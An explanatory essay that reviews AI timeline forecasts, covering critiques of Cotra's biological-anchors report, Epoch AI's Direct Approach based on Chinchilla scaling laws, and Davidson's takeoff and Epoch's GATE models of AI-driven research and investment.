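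Yudkowsky thought AI would come before 2050, either because deep learning would succeed sooner than Cotra expected or because someone would find something better in the meantime, so his case for early dates did not depend on a new paradigm. Alexander gives him credit for this reasoning, since deep learning does seem to be succeeding early.

Yudkowsky was also right that even a modest improvement within deep learning would upset Cotra's calculations if it cut the compute needed by more than half every two years. His example was mixture-of-experts, a technique that trains parts of a network separately and combines them. Efficiency has actually improved about threefold a year, which is several times faster than that. Cotra was right to model algorithmic progress as a fairly smooth trend, but she made it much too slow.

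### The dependence on cheaper hardware

The blogger nostalgebraist argued that Cotra's model was an elaborate wrapper around one assumption, that Moore's law would continue. If compute keeps getting cheaper for long enough, a project can eventually afford anything, even a rerun of evolution, and the choice of anchors hardly matters. Nostalgebraist supported this by changing how far the price of compute falls:

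| Total fall in the price of compute | Probability that TAI is affordable by 2100 |
|---|---|
| None | 34% |
| About 900-fold | 52% |
| About 9-million-fold (Cotra's assumption) | 78% |

Cheaper hardware clearly matters, but over two-fifths of the probability remains even if the price never falls. The first three orders of magnitude of price decline add 18 percentage points and the next four add 26. Each therefore adds about six points, as one would expect from a distribution spread over some twenty orders of magnitude. A tenfold increase in spending or efficiency would have much the same effect as a tenfold fall in price, so the table does not show that hardware prices matter more than the other two.

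Alexander compares the assumption about Moore's law to the assumption that no meteor will hit the Earth first. Cotra needed to make the Moore's law assumption, but she still had to calculate the date. He thinks AGI will probably arrive before hardware stops improving. But nostalgebraist had also, almost as an aside, questioned Cotra's forecast of algorithmic progress, and that forecast turned out to be her biggest mistake. Alexander therefore calls nostalgebraist right in spirit, because a complicated model can depend on one or two rough guesses.

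Other critics reached a similar conclusion from Cotra's growth rates. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* praises her report as the most useful so far, but doubts that it should reduce anyone's uncertainty about the date by much, because Cotra gives a range for the compute requirement but only a single forecast for each trend in what a project can afford. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, called the model overconfident for the same reason.

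If the gap is twelve orders of magnitude, growth of 0.4 orders of magnitude a year closes it in thirty years, and growth of 0.6 closes it in twenty. The record supports this objection more clearly than any other. Cotra published aggressive and conservative versions of her forecast, but her main one gave less than a 10% chance that transformative AI would arrive as early as the typical forecast now predicts.

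### Whether evolution sets an upper limit

Karnofsky's confidence about 2100 comes partly from the evolution anchor, which he expects a project to be able to match by then. But the anchor's 10⁴¹ FLOP covers only the computation in animals' nervous systems. Lin pointed out that a rerun of evolution would also have to simulate a complex environment and bodies through which the brains could act on it. The search would have to cover designs as varied as real brains, and researchers do not know how to specify that range.

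Ahuja and Schmidt collected attempts to put numbers on what the anchor leaves out, and added two of their own:

| What the estimate covers | FLOP |
|---|---|
| Nervous systems alone (Cotra) | 10⁴¹ |
| One simulated environment, in addition | 5 × 10²⁷ to 4 × 10²⁹ |
| Every atom in living things and their surroundings | 10⁶⁰ |
| Earth's energy supply, starting from the physical limit | 10⁴⁵ |
| Earth's energy supply, at the human brain's efficiency | 6 × 10⁴⁰ |
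| Earth's energy supply, at the human body's efficiency | 2 × 10⁴⁰ |

The forecaster Nuño Sempere suggested the examples behind the compute figures for one environment. The video game Minecraft needs hardware that does about 5 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s, and a simulation of the Earth's atmosphere used a machine that does about 4 × 10¹³ FLOP/s. Running either for the 10¹⁶ seconds of evolution would add almost nothing to 10⁴¹ FLOP.

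However, this supplies a single world for 10²¹ animals. Their nervous systems average 10⁴ FLOP/s each, so simulating the environment takes more compute than simulating the brains if it needs more than 10⁴ FLOP/s per animal. Giving every animal its own copy of Minecraft would raise the total to about 5 × 10⁴⁸ FLOP. The right figure depends on how detailed the environment must be for intelligence to evolve, which nobody knows.

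The highest estimate, from a blogger called Meandering Moose, allows one FLOP per second for each atom. It assumes 10¹⁰ people of 10²⁸ atoms each, multiplies by a million to include other life and the environment, and covers 10¹⁶ seconds. Ahuja and Schmidt call the factor of a million arbitrary and doubt that every atom mattered, but they also think one FLOP is far too little to simulate an atom for a second.

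Ege Erdil, another critic of the anchor, started from the Earth's energy supply, about 4 × 10²⁴ joules a year. He used Landauer's principle to calculate the maximum number of bits that this energy could erase. He then lowered that number by about eleven orders of magnitude, mainly because real systems are much less efficient and evolution used only a little of the energy. That left 10³⁶ FLOP a year, or 10⁴⁵ over a billion years. Ahuja and Schmidt replaced the physical limit with the rates at which the human brain and body turn energy into computation.

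They present their two results as upper limits, yet both are lower than Cotra's total for nervous systems alone. Either their limits are too low or her total is too high, although a factor of two to five hardly matters at this scale. An energy limit is also a poor guide to what a simulation would require, because simulating a process can take more energy than the process itself.

Evolution may also have been lucky. We can only ask how intelligence evolved on a planet where it did, so its evolution on Earth does not show that evolution would produce it again. Erdil thinks this could raise the estimate by up to six orders of magnitude. But the estimate might need no correction if the abilities that matter evolved within the past ten million years and the unlikely steps in evolution came much earlier.

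Even a huge upward correction to the evolution anchor would barely change Cotra's dates. The anchor has 10% of the weight, and only a little over half of its probability falls on compute requirements that a project in 2100 could afford. If no project could afford any of them, the probability of transformative AI by 2100 would fall from 78% to about 73%, and the median date of 2052 would hardly move. The objections do undermine the claim that 10⁴¹ FLOP is a safe upper limit on the compute needed.

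Hobbhahn wanted to reduce the anchor's weight to 3% for the opposite reason. He thought evolution was an inefficient way to search and that developers had better ones. The success of gradient descent supports his view, but it doesn't show how much compute a rerun of evolution would take, which developers may never need to know.

### Two other ways to use the anchors

The economist David Roodman proposed fusing the anchors into one model with two levels. Human intelligence did come from two nested processes, since evolution selected genomes over many generations and each brain then learned during its own life. A simple model of this kind would be

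total compute = compute for one lifetime of learning × number of lifetimes tried

If one try takes 10²⁴ FLOP, the compute used in a human lifetime, Cotra's unadjusted lifetime anchor corresponds to one try and her evolution anchor to 10¹⁷ tries. Cotra treats the two as rival hypotheses. Combining them in a single model would make it clearer that several anchors share inputs, so an error in the estimate of the brain's compute would affect all of those anchors. But forecasters would still have to guess how many tries developers need, anywhere from one to 10¹⁷.

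Yudkowsky offers a similar picture for people who insist on using biology. He puts the compute used by evolution at one end of a scale and the compute needed to run one brain at the other, and expects the requirement to move towards the brain as researchers learn more. He reckoned that gradient descent had already moved it ten orders of magnitude. He warns against using the scale to calculate a date, because nobody can measure how fast that knowledge grows.

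In *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* (2021), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo asks what developers could build if they suddenly had a trillion times as much compute as before (12 orders of magnitude, or OOMs). Cotra had asked how much compute transformative AI needs. The increase would give developers about 10³⁵ FLOP, which is Cotra's median estimate, so her distribution implies a roughly even chance that it would be enough.

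Many people find Cotra's distribution too pessimistic once they think of designs for transformative AI, and they then have to revise the distribution. Suppose someone is 90% sure that 10³⁵ FLOP would be enough. That leaves only 10% for higher requirements, and Cotra already assigns 10% to the possibility that even evolution's compute would not be enough. To keep that 10%, this person would have to give almost no weight to the long-horizon and evolution anchors.

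Kokotajlo's question relies more on engineering judgement than on biology, which avoids part of Yudkowsky's objection. But a design can sound convincing when nobody has to make it work. Developers have built very capable models with far less than 10³⁵ FLOP, even after allowing for better algorithms, which supports Kokotajlo's view that Cotra's distribution was too high. These models can't show how much compute TAI needs, though, because nobody has built it yet.

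Kokotajlo still thought everyone should start from Cotra's framework. In a passage quoted in the replies to *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*, he compares it to a proper climate model and compares other methods to extending a graph of past temperatures. Karnofsky also admires the framework, but he had earlier contrasted it with climate models.

### The argument since 2025

Yudkowsky's December 2025 post was mainly about whether a belief that AI was thirty years away had controlled Open Philanthropy's grants. Several people replied that it had not. One quoted Karnofsky, who wrote in 2016 that he gave work on AI such a high priority partly because he saw more than a 10% chance of AGI by 2036. Yudkowsky was not much impressed by such statements, and compared them to an expert's announcement, aboard a sinking ship, that it has a 10% chance of sinking within a week.

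Kokotajlo used Cotra's framework to argue for much earlier dates than hers. Yudkowsky objected that if the same framework can give either 2030 or 2050, people probably start with a date that feels right and then choose inputs that produce it. He had made a similar accusation in 2021, citing the writer Charles Platt's observation that forecasters always put human-level AI about thirty years away. Cotra's 2020 median, 2050, was exactly thirty years away. But her report had tried to show that the same method would also have given about 2050 in earlier years, and her 2022 median of 2040 was only eighteen years away.

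One reply to Yudkowsky's objection compared Cotra's formula to the Drake equation, which multiplies several factors to estimate how many civilisations there are in the galaxy. Drake's own inputs gave anything from a thousand to a hundred million, but bad inputs don't make the equation wrong. This is a fair defence of Cotra's formula, though a formula that can produce almost any date is only as informative as its inputs. Researchers have since been able to check her forecasts of spending, prices and efficiency, but they cannot check the compute requirement, which she based on biology, in the same way.

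Another commenter asked whether Yudkowsky's dates had done better than Cotra's. Yudkowsky had made a half-serious bet that the world would end by 2030, and a remark he made in 2022 implied a date of about 2028. The commenter judged that Yudkowsky would beat Cotra if AI that could run the economy without people arrived before 2037, and put the chance of that at 55%. Yudkowsky replied that saying "I don't know" is better than saying many wrong things.

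Two months later, Alexander judged the anchors more favourably. He thinks a horizon of seconds is too short, because models can already do most tasks that take a person seconds but are not yet AGI. A horizon of years seems too long, since people can finish most projects in less time or divide them up. If Cotra had used only a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days, her results would barely have changed. Alexander can't tell whether averaging the anchors was a good method or Cotra was lucky.

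In arguing against the short horizon, he confuses the length of a task, which METR measures, with the wait for feedback, which can be much shorter. Also, nobody has trained a network with the 10³¹ FLOP of Cotra's short-horizon anchor, so the anchor hasn't been tested.

A reader of Alexander's article suspected that social pressure had pushed Open Philanthropy's reports towards late dates, but admitted that this is hard to disprove. Cotra's main errors did all make her dates later. But the largest was about algorithmic progress, and a simpler explanation for it is that she had spent little time on the subject.

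## Estimating the requirement from language-model scaling laws

A compute requirement based on the brain is hard to check, but researchers can measure how language models improve with more training compute. *Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (Barnett and Besiroglu, 2023) uses such measurements instead of biology to estimate how much compute it would take to train a language model whose scientific papers an expert could not tell from those written by humans. Epoch AI, where Barnett and Besiroglu worked, calls this method the Direct Approach.

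### The Chinchilla law

A language model processes text as tokens, which average about three-quarters of a word. At each point it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is the average of −ln(probability) over the tokens that actually come next.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models at DeepMind, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters and 5 billion to 500 billion tokens of data. They fitted this formula to the final losses:

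L(N, D) = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the irreducible loss, which even a perfect predictor would have because nobody can know exactly what a writer will put next. The second term is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters, and the third is the extra loss from training on limited data. With their constants, the formula is

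L = 1.69 + 406 ÷ N^0.339 + 411 ÷ D^0.285

Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, so a developer with a fixed compute budget has to choose between a larger model and more data. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that the two should grow in equal proportion. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It clearly outperformed DeepMind's Gopher, which used the same compute but had four times as many parameters and much less data.

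When a developer divides the budget in the best way, the excess loss (everything above E) falls as a power of compute. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) gives the exponent as αβ ÷ (α + β), which is 0.155 for these constants:

excess loss ≈ 814 × (compute ÷ 6)^−0.155

Halving the excess therefore takes almost 90 times as much compute.

### From loss to a judge's verdict

Barnett and Besiroglu interpret the excess loss by imagining a judge who reads a text one token at a time to decide whether a person or the model wrote it. An ideal judge knows the exact probability of each token under both hypotheses. On average, each token gives this judge evidence equal to the excess loss, measured on the same logarithmic scale.

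Suppose the judge starts with even odds and stops at 90% confidence, when the odds are nine to one. Reaching that point takes ln 9, or 2.20 units of evidence. The judge stops on the right answer 90% of the time and on the wrong one 10% of the time, so the average evidence in the right direction is 0.9 × 2.20 − 0.1 × 2.20 = 1.76. This gives

tokens an ideal judge needs ≈ 1.76 ÷ excess loss

Chinchilla's excess loss is about 0.23 by the formula, so an ideal judge would need only eight tokens to identify its text.

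People are much worse than an ideal judge at telling a model's text from a human's. Barnett and Besiroglu assume that a human expert needs a fixed multiple of the ideal judge's tokens, which they call the slowdown. An expert who notices only a fiftieth of the evidence has a slowdown of 50. Barnett and Besiroglu had no measurements of the slowdown, so they polled Epoch AI's staff, whose median answer was about 53. With that slowdown, Chinchilla's text would pass as human for about 410 tokens, or 300 words.

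They also proposed an experiment to measure the slowdown. Volunteers would reveal a text word by word and stop when they were 90% sure who wrote it, with rewards for speed and for accurate confidence. Repeating this with different kinds of text would show whether the slowdown is constant.

The last step is to choose the length of text over which the model must pass as human. Barnett and Besiroglu illustrate this with chess. If a grandmaster needs 250 moves to tell a program from another grandmaster, and nearly all games are shorter than that, the program should play about as well as a grandmaster. For transformative AI, they chose scientific research as the task, because automating it would probably speed up economic growth. Epoch AI estimates that a typical paper is about 5,600 tokens long.

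### From 5,600 tokens to a training run

If a human expert needs 5,600 tokens and has a slowdown of 53, an ideal judge needs about 106. The rest follows from the two formulas above:

excess loss = 1.76 ÷ 106 ≈ 0.0167

compute ≈ 6 × (814 ÷ 0.0167)^(1 ÷ 0.155) ≈ 10³¹ FLOP

The best model for this budget would have about 9 × 10¹³ parameters and train on 2 × 10¹⁶ tokens. Cotra's short-horizon anchor also has a median of 10³¹ FLOP, for a network about three times as large. Small changes to the inputs would remove this close agreement. Multiplying the text length by ten multiplies the compute by about three million, because the exponent is so small.

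The slowdown affects the estimate just as much. If people were ideal judges, the same calculation would give about 10⁴² FLOP, so accounting for their imperfect judgment lowers the requirement by eleven orders of magnitude.

The median text length in the staff poll was about 21,000 tokens, well above the length of one paper. This alone raises the requirement from 10³¹ to 6 × 10³⁴ FLOP. The poll's 70% range was about 3,000 to 142,000 tokens for the length and 10 to 290 for the slowdown. If the two are independent, the middle 80% of the resulting distribution covers about eighteen orders of magnitude. Barnett and Besiroglu criticised Cotra's distribution for covering more than twenty, and theirs is hardly more informative, although they could narrow it by experiment.

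They call the result an upper bound because a model can be competent without resembling a person. A Go program can play very well and still be easy to tell from a human player. Developers might also find a way to automate research that takes less compute than imitating researchers, or AI might transform the economy in some other way. Epoch AI thought the bound was probably no more than a few orders of magnitude too high, as long as developers kept building models that predict the next token. It therefore moved each requirement two-sevenths of the way, in orders of magnitude, towards 10²⁵ FLOP, the scale of the largest training run in 2023. For example, a requirement of 10³² FLOP becomes 10³⁰.

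Like Cotra, Epoch AI reduced the probability of requirements close to what developers had already tried. Ruling out everything below 10²⁵ and nothing above it would have made the distribution jump at that point, so Epoch AI used a model in which the chance of TAI rises smoothly with the size of the run.

### The dates

Astral Codex Ten's retrospective gives growth rates of 3.6-fold a year for compute and threefold a year for efficiency, which together close about one order of magnitude a year. At that rate, the gap between 10²⁵ and 10³¹ FLOP in the 5,600-token example would close in about six years, around 2029. For the longer text of 21,000 tokens, the gap would close in 2032 or 2033.

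Epoch AI's own model adds limits on spending and efficiency, and treats nearly every input as uncertain. Early versions gave a median date of 2036 for TAI. Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting*, a May 2024 guide to the method, reports a median of 2033. The last version on Epoch AI's site has a median of 2029, with a 57% chance of TAI by 2030 and 91% by 2100. Part of the change came in October 2023, when Epoch AI replaced the spending trend for the largest training runs with a faster one for all significant runs. Epoch AI describes the results as what current trends imply, not as its overall view.

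Convergence Analysis changed the inputs to see how far the 2033 median would move. Requiring text ten times as long moved the median to 2057. Assuming that human judges are only two to five times slower than an ideal judge moved it to 2076.

Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute also reran the model with inputs from the 2022 forecasting tournament, in *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*. They replaced three of Epoch AI's inputs and kept its compute requirement:

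| Input or result | Epoch AI | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest training run | $60 million (2023) | $35 million (2024) | $60 million (2024) |
| Yearly growth in spending | 34% to 91% | 6% to 11% | 6% to 20% |
| Yearly gain in efficiency, in orders of magnitude | 0.21 to 0.65 | 0.09 to 0.20 | 0.15 to 0.23 |
| TAI by 2050 | 70% | 38% | 49% |
| TAI by 2100 | 80% | 66% | 74% |
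| Median date | 2036 | 2065 | 2052 |

Spending growth made the most difference, closely followed by efficiency. The superforecasters' inputs give an earlier date here than in Cotra's model, where the median was about 2090, but still a much later one than Epoch AI's. The forecasters would probably have rejected this model too. With the experts' inputs, the Direct Approach gives a 65% chance of TAI by 2070, but the experts' own median forecast was 16%. The superforecasters disagreed with the model even more.

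### Whether matching text means matching competence

Barnett and Besiroglu's main assumption is that "indistinguishability implies competence". This assumption is persuasive when the text contains all the work. A model that could keep writing new proofs as good as a mathematician's would have to be able to do mathematics, because an expert can check each step.

An experimental paper is different because it reports laboratory measurements. A language model could write a plausible table of results for an experiment that never took place. Even an ideal judge could not object if the numbers were as likely as real ones, because the judge compares probabilities instead of repeating the experiment. A model that passed the test might reason like a scientist, but it would still need access to instruments and the ability to use them to run experiments.

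Allowing for human judges weakens the assumption further. In the 5,600-token example, an ideal judge who read the whole paper would gather about 93 units of evidence, enough for odds of roughly 10⁴⁰ to one. The human expert misses almost all of this evidence. That hardly matters if the missed evidence concerns word choice, but some of it could be subtle errors of reasoning, in which case the paper would pass as human-written without being as good.

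The mathematics also has a gap. A model's loss is an average over text that people wrote, so it determines how quickly a judge recognises human text as human, but not how quickly the judge recognises the model's text. That depends on how often the model writes things that people almost never would. A model can predict each next word of a human paper well and still become incoherent when it continues from its own sentences.

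Evidence is mixed on whether lower loss brings more ability. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) compares models trained on repeated and on paraphrased text, and finds that loss alone predicts their performance on other tasks, whatever the training settings. But *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes such predictions as still difficult in general, partly because performance on some tasks gets worse with scale, or gets worse before it improves. It seems safe to expect a model with much lower loss to be more capable overall, but not to infer from its loss whether it can do research.

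### Whether the law holds that far

The calculation extends the Chinchilla law to a run of 10³¹ FLOP, about twenty million times as large as Chinchilla's. Tests of scaling laws usually cover a much smaller range. *Predict before you train* (2026), one of the better tests, fitted a law to small particle-physics models and predicted the losses of five larger ones, with up to 113 times the compute, to within 1%.

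Even that accuracy would not be enough here, because one per cent of a loss of 1.7 is 0.017, as much as the excess loss in the example. Errors also tend to grow the further one extrapolates. On one collection of training runs, *Skaling* (2026) reports that the Chinchilla formula's average error rises from 0.8% within the fitted range to 2.5% far outside it. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) explains that a small error in the exponent matters more at greater distances, and that uncertainty about the irreducible loss adds to the problem.

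The original constants were also wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of DeepMind's data points from a published graph and fitted the formula again. They found that DeepMind's fitting program had stopped too early, which one of the original authors confirmed. The published confidence intervals were so narrow that they would have required about 600,000 training runs. The corrected formula is

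L = 1.82 + 482 ÷ N^0.348 + 2,085 ÷ D^0.366

For the same 5,600 tokens and the same slowdown, it gives about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, roughly seventy times less than before. At the growth rates above, that moves the date from 2029 to 2027. Convergence Analysis found a similar change when it put the corrected constants into an earlier version of Epoch AI's model. The median requirement fell from 10³⁶ to 10³⁴ FLOP and the median date from 2054 to 2044.

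Other errors could raise the requirement. DeepMind's models had enough fresh text, but the run in the example needs about 400 times as many tokens as Chinchilla used, even with the corrected constants. *InfoLaw* (2026), a study of models trained on repeated data of varying quality, finds that the usual law predicts too low a loss at high compute. Barnett and Besiroglu also applied a law for general text to scientific papers, which may be harder or easier to learn.

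*(Mis)Fitting* (2025) surveys more than fifty papers on scaling laws and concludes that choices about training and curve fitting can change the results significantly. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025), however, confirms DeepMind's advice on how to divide compute between parameters and data. That advice can be right even if the formula is very inaccurate at 10³¹ FLOP, because the advice depends on the balance between the formula's two terms, not on how small they eventually become.

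### Reinforcement learning after pretraining

The Chinchilla law covers only pretraining, but much of what models can now do comes from the reinforcement learning that follows it. This training rewards a model for code that passes its tests or for correct answers, even if no person would have written them that way. As with the Go program, a model can therefore become more competent while its text becomes easier to distinguish from a person's.

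Reinforcement learning does not refute the upper bound, because if 10³¹ FLOP of pretraining would be enough by itself, it would still be enough when developers have a second method. But the bound becomes a less accurate estimate of the compute TAI needs. Models already complete long software tasks after far smaller training runs. Epoch AI made a modest downward adjustment on the assumption that imitation would remain nearly as efficient as the best alternative, which now looks doubtful.

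The method has no obvious extension to this second stage. Researchers have found power laws in reinforcement learning too, as Barnett and Besiroglu point out, so a forecaster could fit a curve of reward against compute. But reward does not measure how far a model's behaviour is from a person's, so the forecaster cannot use the argument about the judge to turn reward into a threshold for TAI. The forecaster would need another way to decide how much reward is enough, such as testing which jobs the model can do.

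## Models in which AI progress raises its own funding and speed

In Cotra's model and the Direct Approach, spending and algorithmic efficiency follow preset trends no matter what AI can do. But AI that writes good code can speed up AI research, and revenue from AI can help pay for the next system. Two later models include these effects. Tom Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), written for Open Philanthropy, is mainly about research, while Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) is mainly about investment.

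### Davidson's gap

Davidson asks how long it would take to get from AI that could automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. He weights tasks by their economic value in 2020. AI counts as able to automate a task if organisations would profit from using it and could adapt their work within a year. There must also be enough compute to run enough copies to replace the people who now do the task. About half of the world's $100 trillion output goes to workers, so automating 20% of their work would be worth roughly $10 trillion a year.

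AI that could do every cognitive task as well as a professional is a stricter target than TAI. Davidson's best guess is that training it would take 10³⁶ FLOP with 2020 algorithms, ten times Cotra's median. He calls the ratio between this requirement and the requirement for 20% of tasks the effective FLOP gap:

gap = 10³⁶ ÷ 10³² = 10⁴, or four orders of magnitude

The evidence for the size of the gap is thin. GPT-3 used about 300 times as much training compute as GPT-2, and Davidson guesses that two more improvements of that size might get from 20% to 100%, which suggests a gap of about five orders of magnitude. A comparison with human brains suggests a smaller gap. A brain 10% larger is associated with about five extra IQ points, so a brain ten times as large would add about 120, though this is a very speculative extrapolation. A model ten times as large needs perhaps 100 times the training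 compute, which makes the gap two orders of magnitude. Davidson considers a gap of one to eight orders of magnitude plausible.

### The loop from automation to research

Effective compute is again the product of spending, FLOP per dollar and algorithmic efficiency (software, for short). Davidson does not extend past trends in software and chip prices. He estimates how much each has improved for a given amount of research, then projects the research. If r is the number of times efficiency doubles whenever the total research done so far doubles, then

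growth in efficiency = r × growth in total research

He puts r at about 1.25 for software and 5 for hardware, so if the total amount of software research grows by 25% a year, software improves by about 31% a year.

Investment depends on a "wake-up", the moment when companies and governments grasp how much AI is worth. Davidson's main inputs are:

| Input | Best guess |
|---|---|
| Requirement for all cognitive tasks | 10³⁶ FLOP |
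| Effective FLOP gap | 10⁴ |
| Wake-up | When AI could automate 6% of tasks |
| World spending on AI computation | Doubles every 3 years after wake-up |
| Share of it used for the largest run | Triples yearly after wake-up, up to a cap |
| People and equipment in hardware research | Grow 4% a year, then 17% after wake-up |
| People in software research | Grow 20% a year, then 25% after wake-up |

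AI then adds its own labour. Suppose it takes over half of all tasks. The people who did them move to the other half, so each remaining task has twice as many workers. If AI keeps pace on its own tasks, total output doubles. AI can do much more than keep pace because it is cheap to copy, but the extra work is worth less and less while the human tasks hold everything else up. If AI takes over a share x of the tasks, output rises by a factor between

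1 ÷ (1 − x) and 1 ÷ (1 − x)^(1 − 1/ρ)

The number ρ describes how well more work on one task makes up for less on another, and a more negative value means a tighter bottleneck. Davidson uses −0.5, which makes the second exponent 3. Automating 20% of tasks then multiplies output by 1.25 to 2, automating half multiplies it by 2 to 8, and automating three-quarters multiplies it by 4 to 64.

The same formula applies to research. More research improves software and chips, which increases the effective compute of the next training run, and the resulting AI can do more of the research. AI also makes the economy larger, so the same share of output pays for a larger run.

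The full model also includes tasks that only machinery can do. Davidson's "wild guess" is that unlimited AGI with no extra equipment would raise world output about sixfold and speed up hardware research about a hundredfold.

### Three years from 20% to 100%

Without help from AI, effective compute would grow by about half an order of magnitude a year, so crossing a gap of four orders of magnitude would take eight years. A more careful version of this calculation gives twelve years. When Davidson adds automation, the time falls to five years.

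To allow for uncertainty, he ran 10,000 simulations with different inputs, taking the requirements from Cotra's distribution and multiplying them by ten for the stricter target. The median time from 20% to 100% was 2.9 years. This is shorter than five years partly because the gap can't be wide when the requirement is low, and partly because AI research may be easier to automate than the rest of the economy. The time was less than ten months in 10% of simulations and more than twelve years in another 10%.

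The median date for AI that could automate all cognitive tasks was 2043. (The online *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives 2045 and 3.6 years instead.) Cotra's framework, with the same distribution of requirements, gives 2053. Most of this ten-year difference comes from the help of early AI, and some of the rest comes from faster growth in spending.

Most of the acceleration comes at the very end, as the median doubling times in the simulations show:

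| Years before full automation | FLOP per dollar doubles in | Software doubles in | World output doubles in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.1 years | 2.9 years | 21 years |
| 5 | 2.7 years | 2.4 years | 8.4 years |
| 2 | 1.2 years | 1.2 years | 2.4 years |
| 1 | 0.3 years | 0.2 years | 0.7 years |

Davidson thinks the figures for world output are too fast, because the model lets companies use new AI immediately.

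Even with the feedback loop, the forecast still depends on Cotra's estimate. With requirements centred on 10³¹ FLOP, the median date moves from 2043 to 2034 and the passage shortens to 1.7 years. Davidson found that the training requirement affected the length of the passage more than any other input, including the gap itself. He assumed that software for AGI had been doubling only every 2.5 years, and estimated that a faster rate could bring the date forward by two to five years. Forecasters reran the model with newer data in 2025.

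### How the gap misbehaves

In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, one of Davidson's reviewers urged him to warn readers that a narrower gap delays AGI. If the compute required for AI to do all tasks stays at 10³⁶ FLOP, a narrow gap means that AI is of little use until shortly before it can do them all, so it has hardly any time to help with the research.

The model's code also uses the gap to set the requirements for automating less than 20% of tasks, which is harder to defend. With the default inputs, AI that can do 5% of tasks needs about 4 × 10³⁰ FLOP. If we learned that the hardest tasks need a thousand times more compute than we thought, 10³⁹ FLOP, but that 20% of tasks still need 10³², the gap would widen to seven orders of magnitude. The requirement for 5% would then drop to 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP, less than a tenth of what it was, and the wake-up would come about two and a half years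 sooner, although we would have learned nothing about the easy tasks.

This assumes that if hard tasks vary widely in difficulty, easy ones probably do too. That may be reasonable for a first guess at the gap. The assumption fails when new evidence is only about the hard tasks, such as evidence that they need feedback over months.

The reviewer also thought that much of the evidence for the gap measured the wrong thing. The relevant quantity is how much more compute the hardest valuable task needs than the easiest one. Progress within a single field, such as Go, is weak evidence of this, since AI has passed the best people in some fields and barely started in others. Comparisons of brain sizes give at best a lower bound on the gap, but Davidson averaged them with the other estimates. If the reviewer is right, the gap is wider than Davidson estimated and the transition would take more than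 three years.

Yet the reviewer also thought AGI might come much sooner than the model implied, through a new trick that efficiency measures don't capture. The example was chain of thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Gains from better designs may also grow with scale. One comparison found that the transformer, the design behind current language models, had a larger advantage over an older type of network as training compute increased. The reviewer calculated that extending this pattern from 10²⁴ to 10³⁶ FLOP would make the transformer's advantage about 150 times as large. In Davidson's model, by contrast, a gain in software is the same multiple at every scale.

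### What Davidson left out

In the model, AI is used as soon as it is developed, and people whose tasks it takes over start other work at once. The model also leaves out data as an input, although a lack of data may slow AI's learning of some tasks. Davidson's own forecast lengthens takeoff by about 30% to allow for such frictions, but it also adds about ten percentage points to the probability that takeoff lasts less than a year, mostly because AI might improve in a sudden jump.

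He expects the delays to matter less in AI research than elsewhere, because developers can use a new model internally without waiting for customers or regulators. In a later discussion, Davidson made a similar point about workers. AI might replace every truck driver, but he did not expect it to take over a whole job within AI research, so fewer researchers would have to find new work. This is a good answer for coding but a weaker one for chips, since a better design is no use until somebody builds the factory. The model does include a delay for that.

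The reviewer also argued that growth can keep accelerating without limit only if the delay between inventing something and using it shrinks towards zero. A fixed delay of even a few months would eventually cap the growth rate. Davidson allowed for delays by narrowing the gap in his model, but that does not reproduce this cap.

Davidson conceded that leaving out companies' incentives to invest was "a significant weakness". The wake-up at 6% is an assumption about when people will notice AI's value. Its best-guess date was around 2034, about a decade after investors noticed.

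### How GATE derives investment

GATE replaces the wake-up with a calculation. An imaginary planner decides each year how to divide the world's output:

consumption + chips + hardware research + software research + other capital ≤ output

The planner chooses the plan that gives people the most benefit from consumption over all future years. Benefits count for 5% less with each year they are delayed, and an extra dollar is worth less to people the richer they are. Under the best plan, an extra dollar spent on chips, research or factories does exactly as much good as an extra dollar consumed today.

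For preferences like these, standard growth theory gives a simple rule:

growth in consumption per person = (return on investment − β) ÷ η

Here β is the 5% discount, and η describes how quickly extra consumption loses value as people consume more, which GATE sets at 1.45. If investment earns 30% a year, the planner wants consumption to grow by about 17% a year. For that, people have to consume less now and invest the difference.

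The return on AI comes from running "digital workers" on tasks that AI can already do, and from training larger models that can do more tasks. *GATE* links the share of tasks to effective compute, C, by

share automated = 10% + 90% × log₁₀(C ÷ C₀) ÷ gap

where C₀ is the level at which the share starts to rise. Full automation requires 10^36.5 FLOP by default, with a range of 10³³ to 10⁴¹, and Epoch AI took both from Cotra's report. The default gap is about six orders of magnitude, so C₀ is about 4 × 10³⁰ FLOP, and each tenfold increase beyond it automates another 15% of tasks. Using more compute to run a model can also make up for up to 2.5 orders of magnitude of training.

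The compute requirement that GATE takes from Cotra is probably too high, even if Cotra's estimates are right, because they assume the algorithms of 2020 and GATE measures effective compute relative to those of 2025. If algorithms became three times more efficient each year, five years of gains would lower the requirement from 10^36.5 to about 10^34 FLOP.

Several frictions slow the planner down. Chips lose 30% of their value a year, and expanding the supply quickly is expensive. With GATE's default inputs, buying new chips equal to half the existing stock within a year costs almost four times the normal price, and buying chips equal to the whole stock in that time costs ten times the normal price. Research also has steeply diminishing returns, so doubling research spending makes efficiency grow only about 10% faster.

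### Twenty-five trillion dollars

Despite these frictions, the planner would have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*. That is nearly a quarter of the world's output and fifty times the $500 billion that OpenAI and its partners announced for their Stargate data centres. *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025) reports that spending on compute alone might exceed 10% of world output, about fifty times the actual level. Cotra, by comparison, capped a single training run at 1% of the largest economy's GDP.

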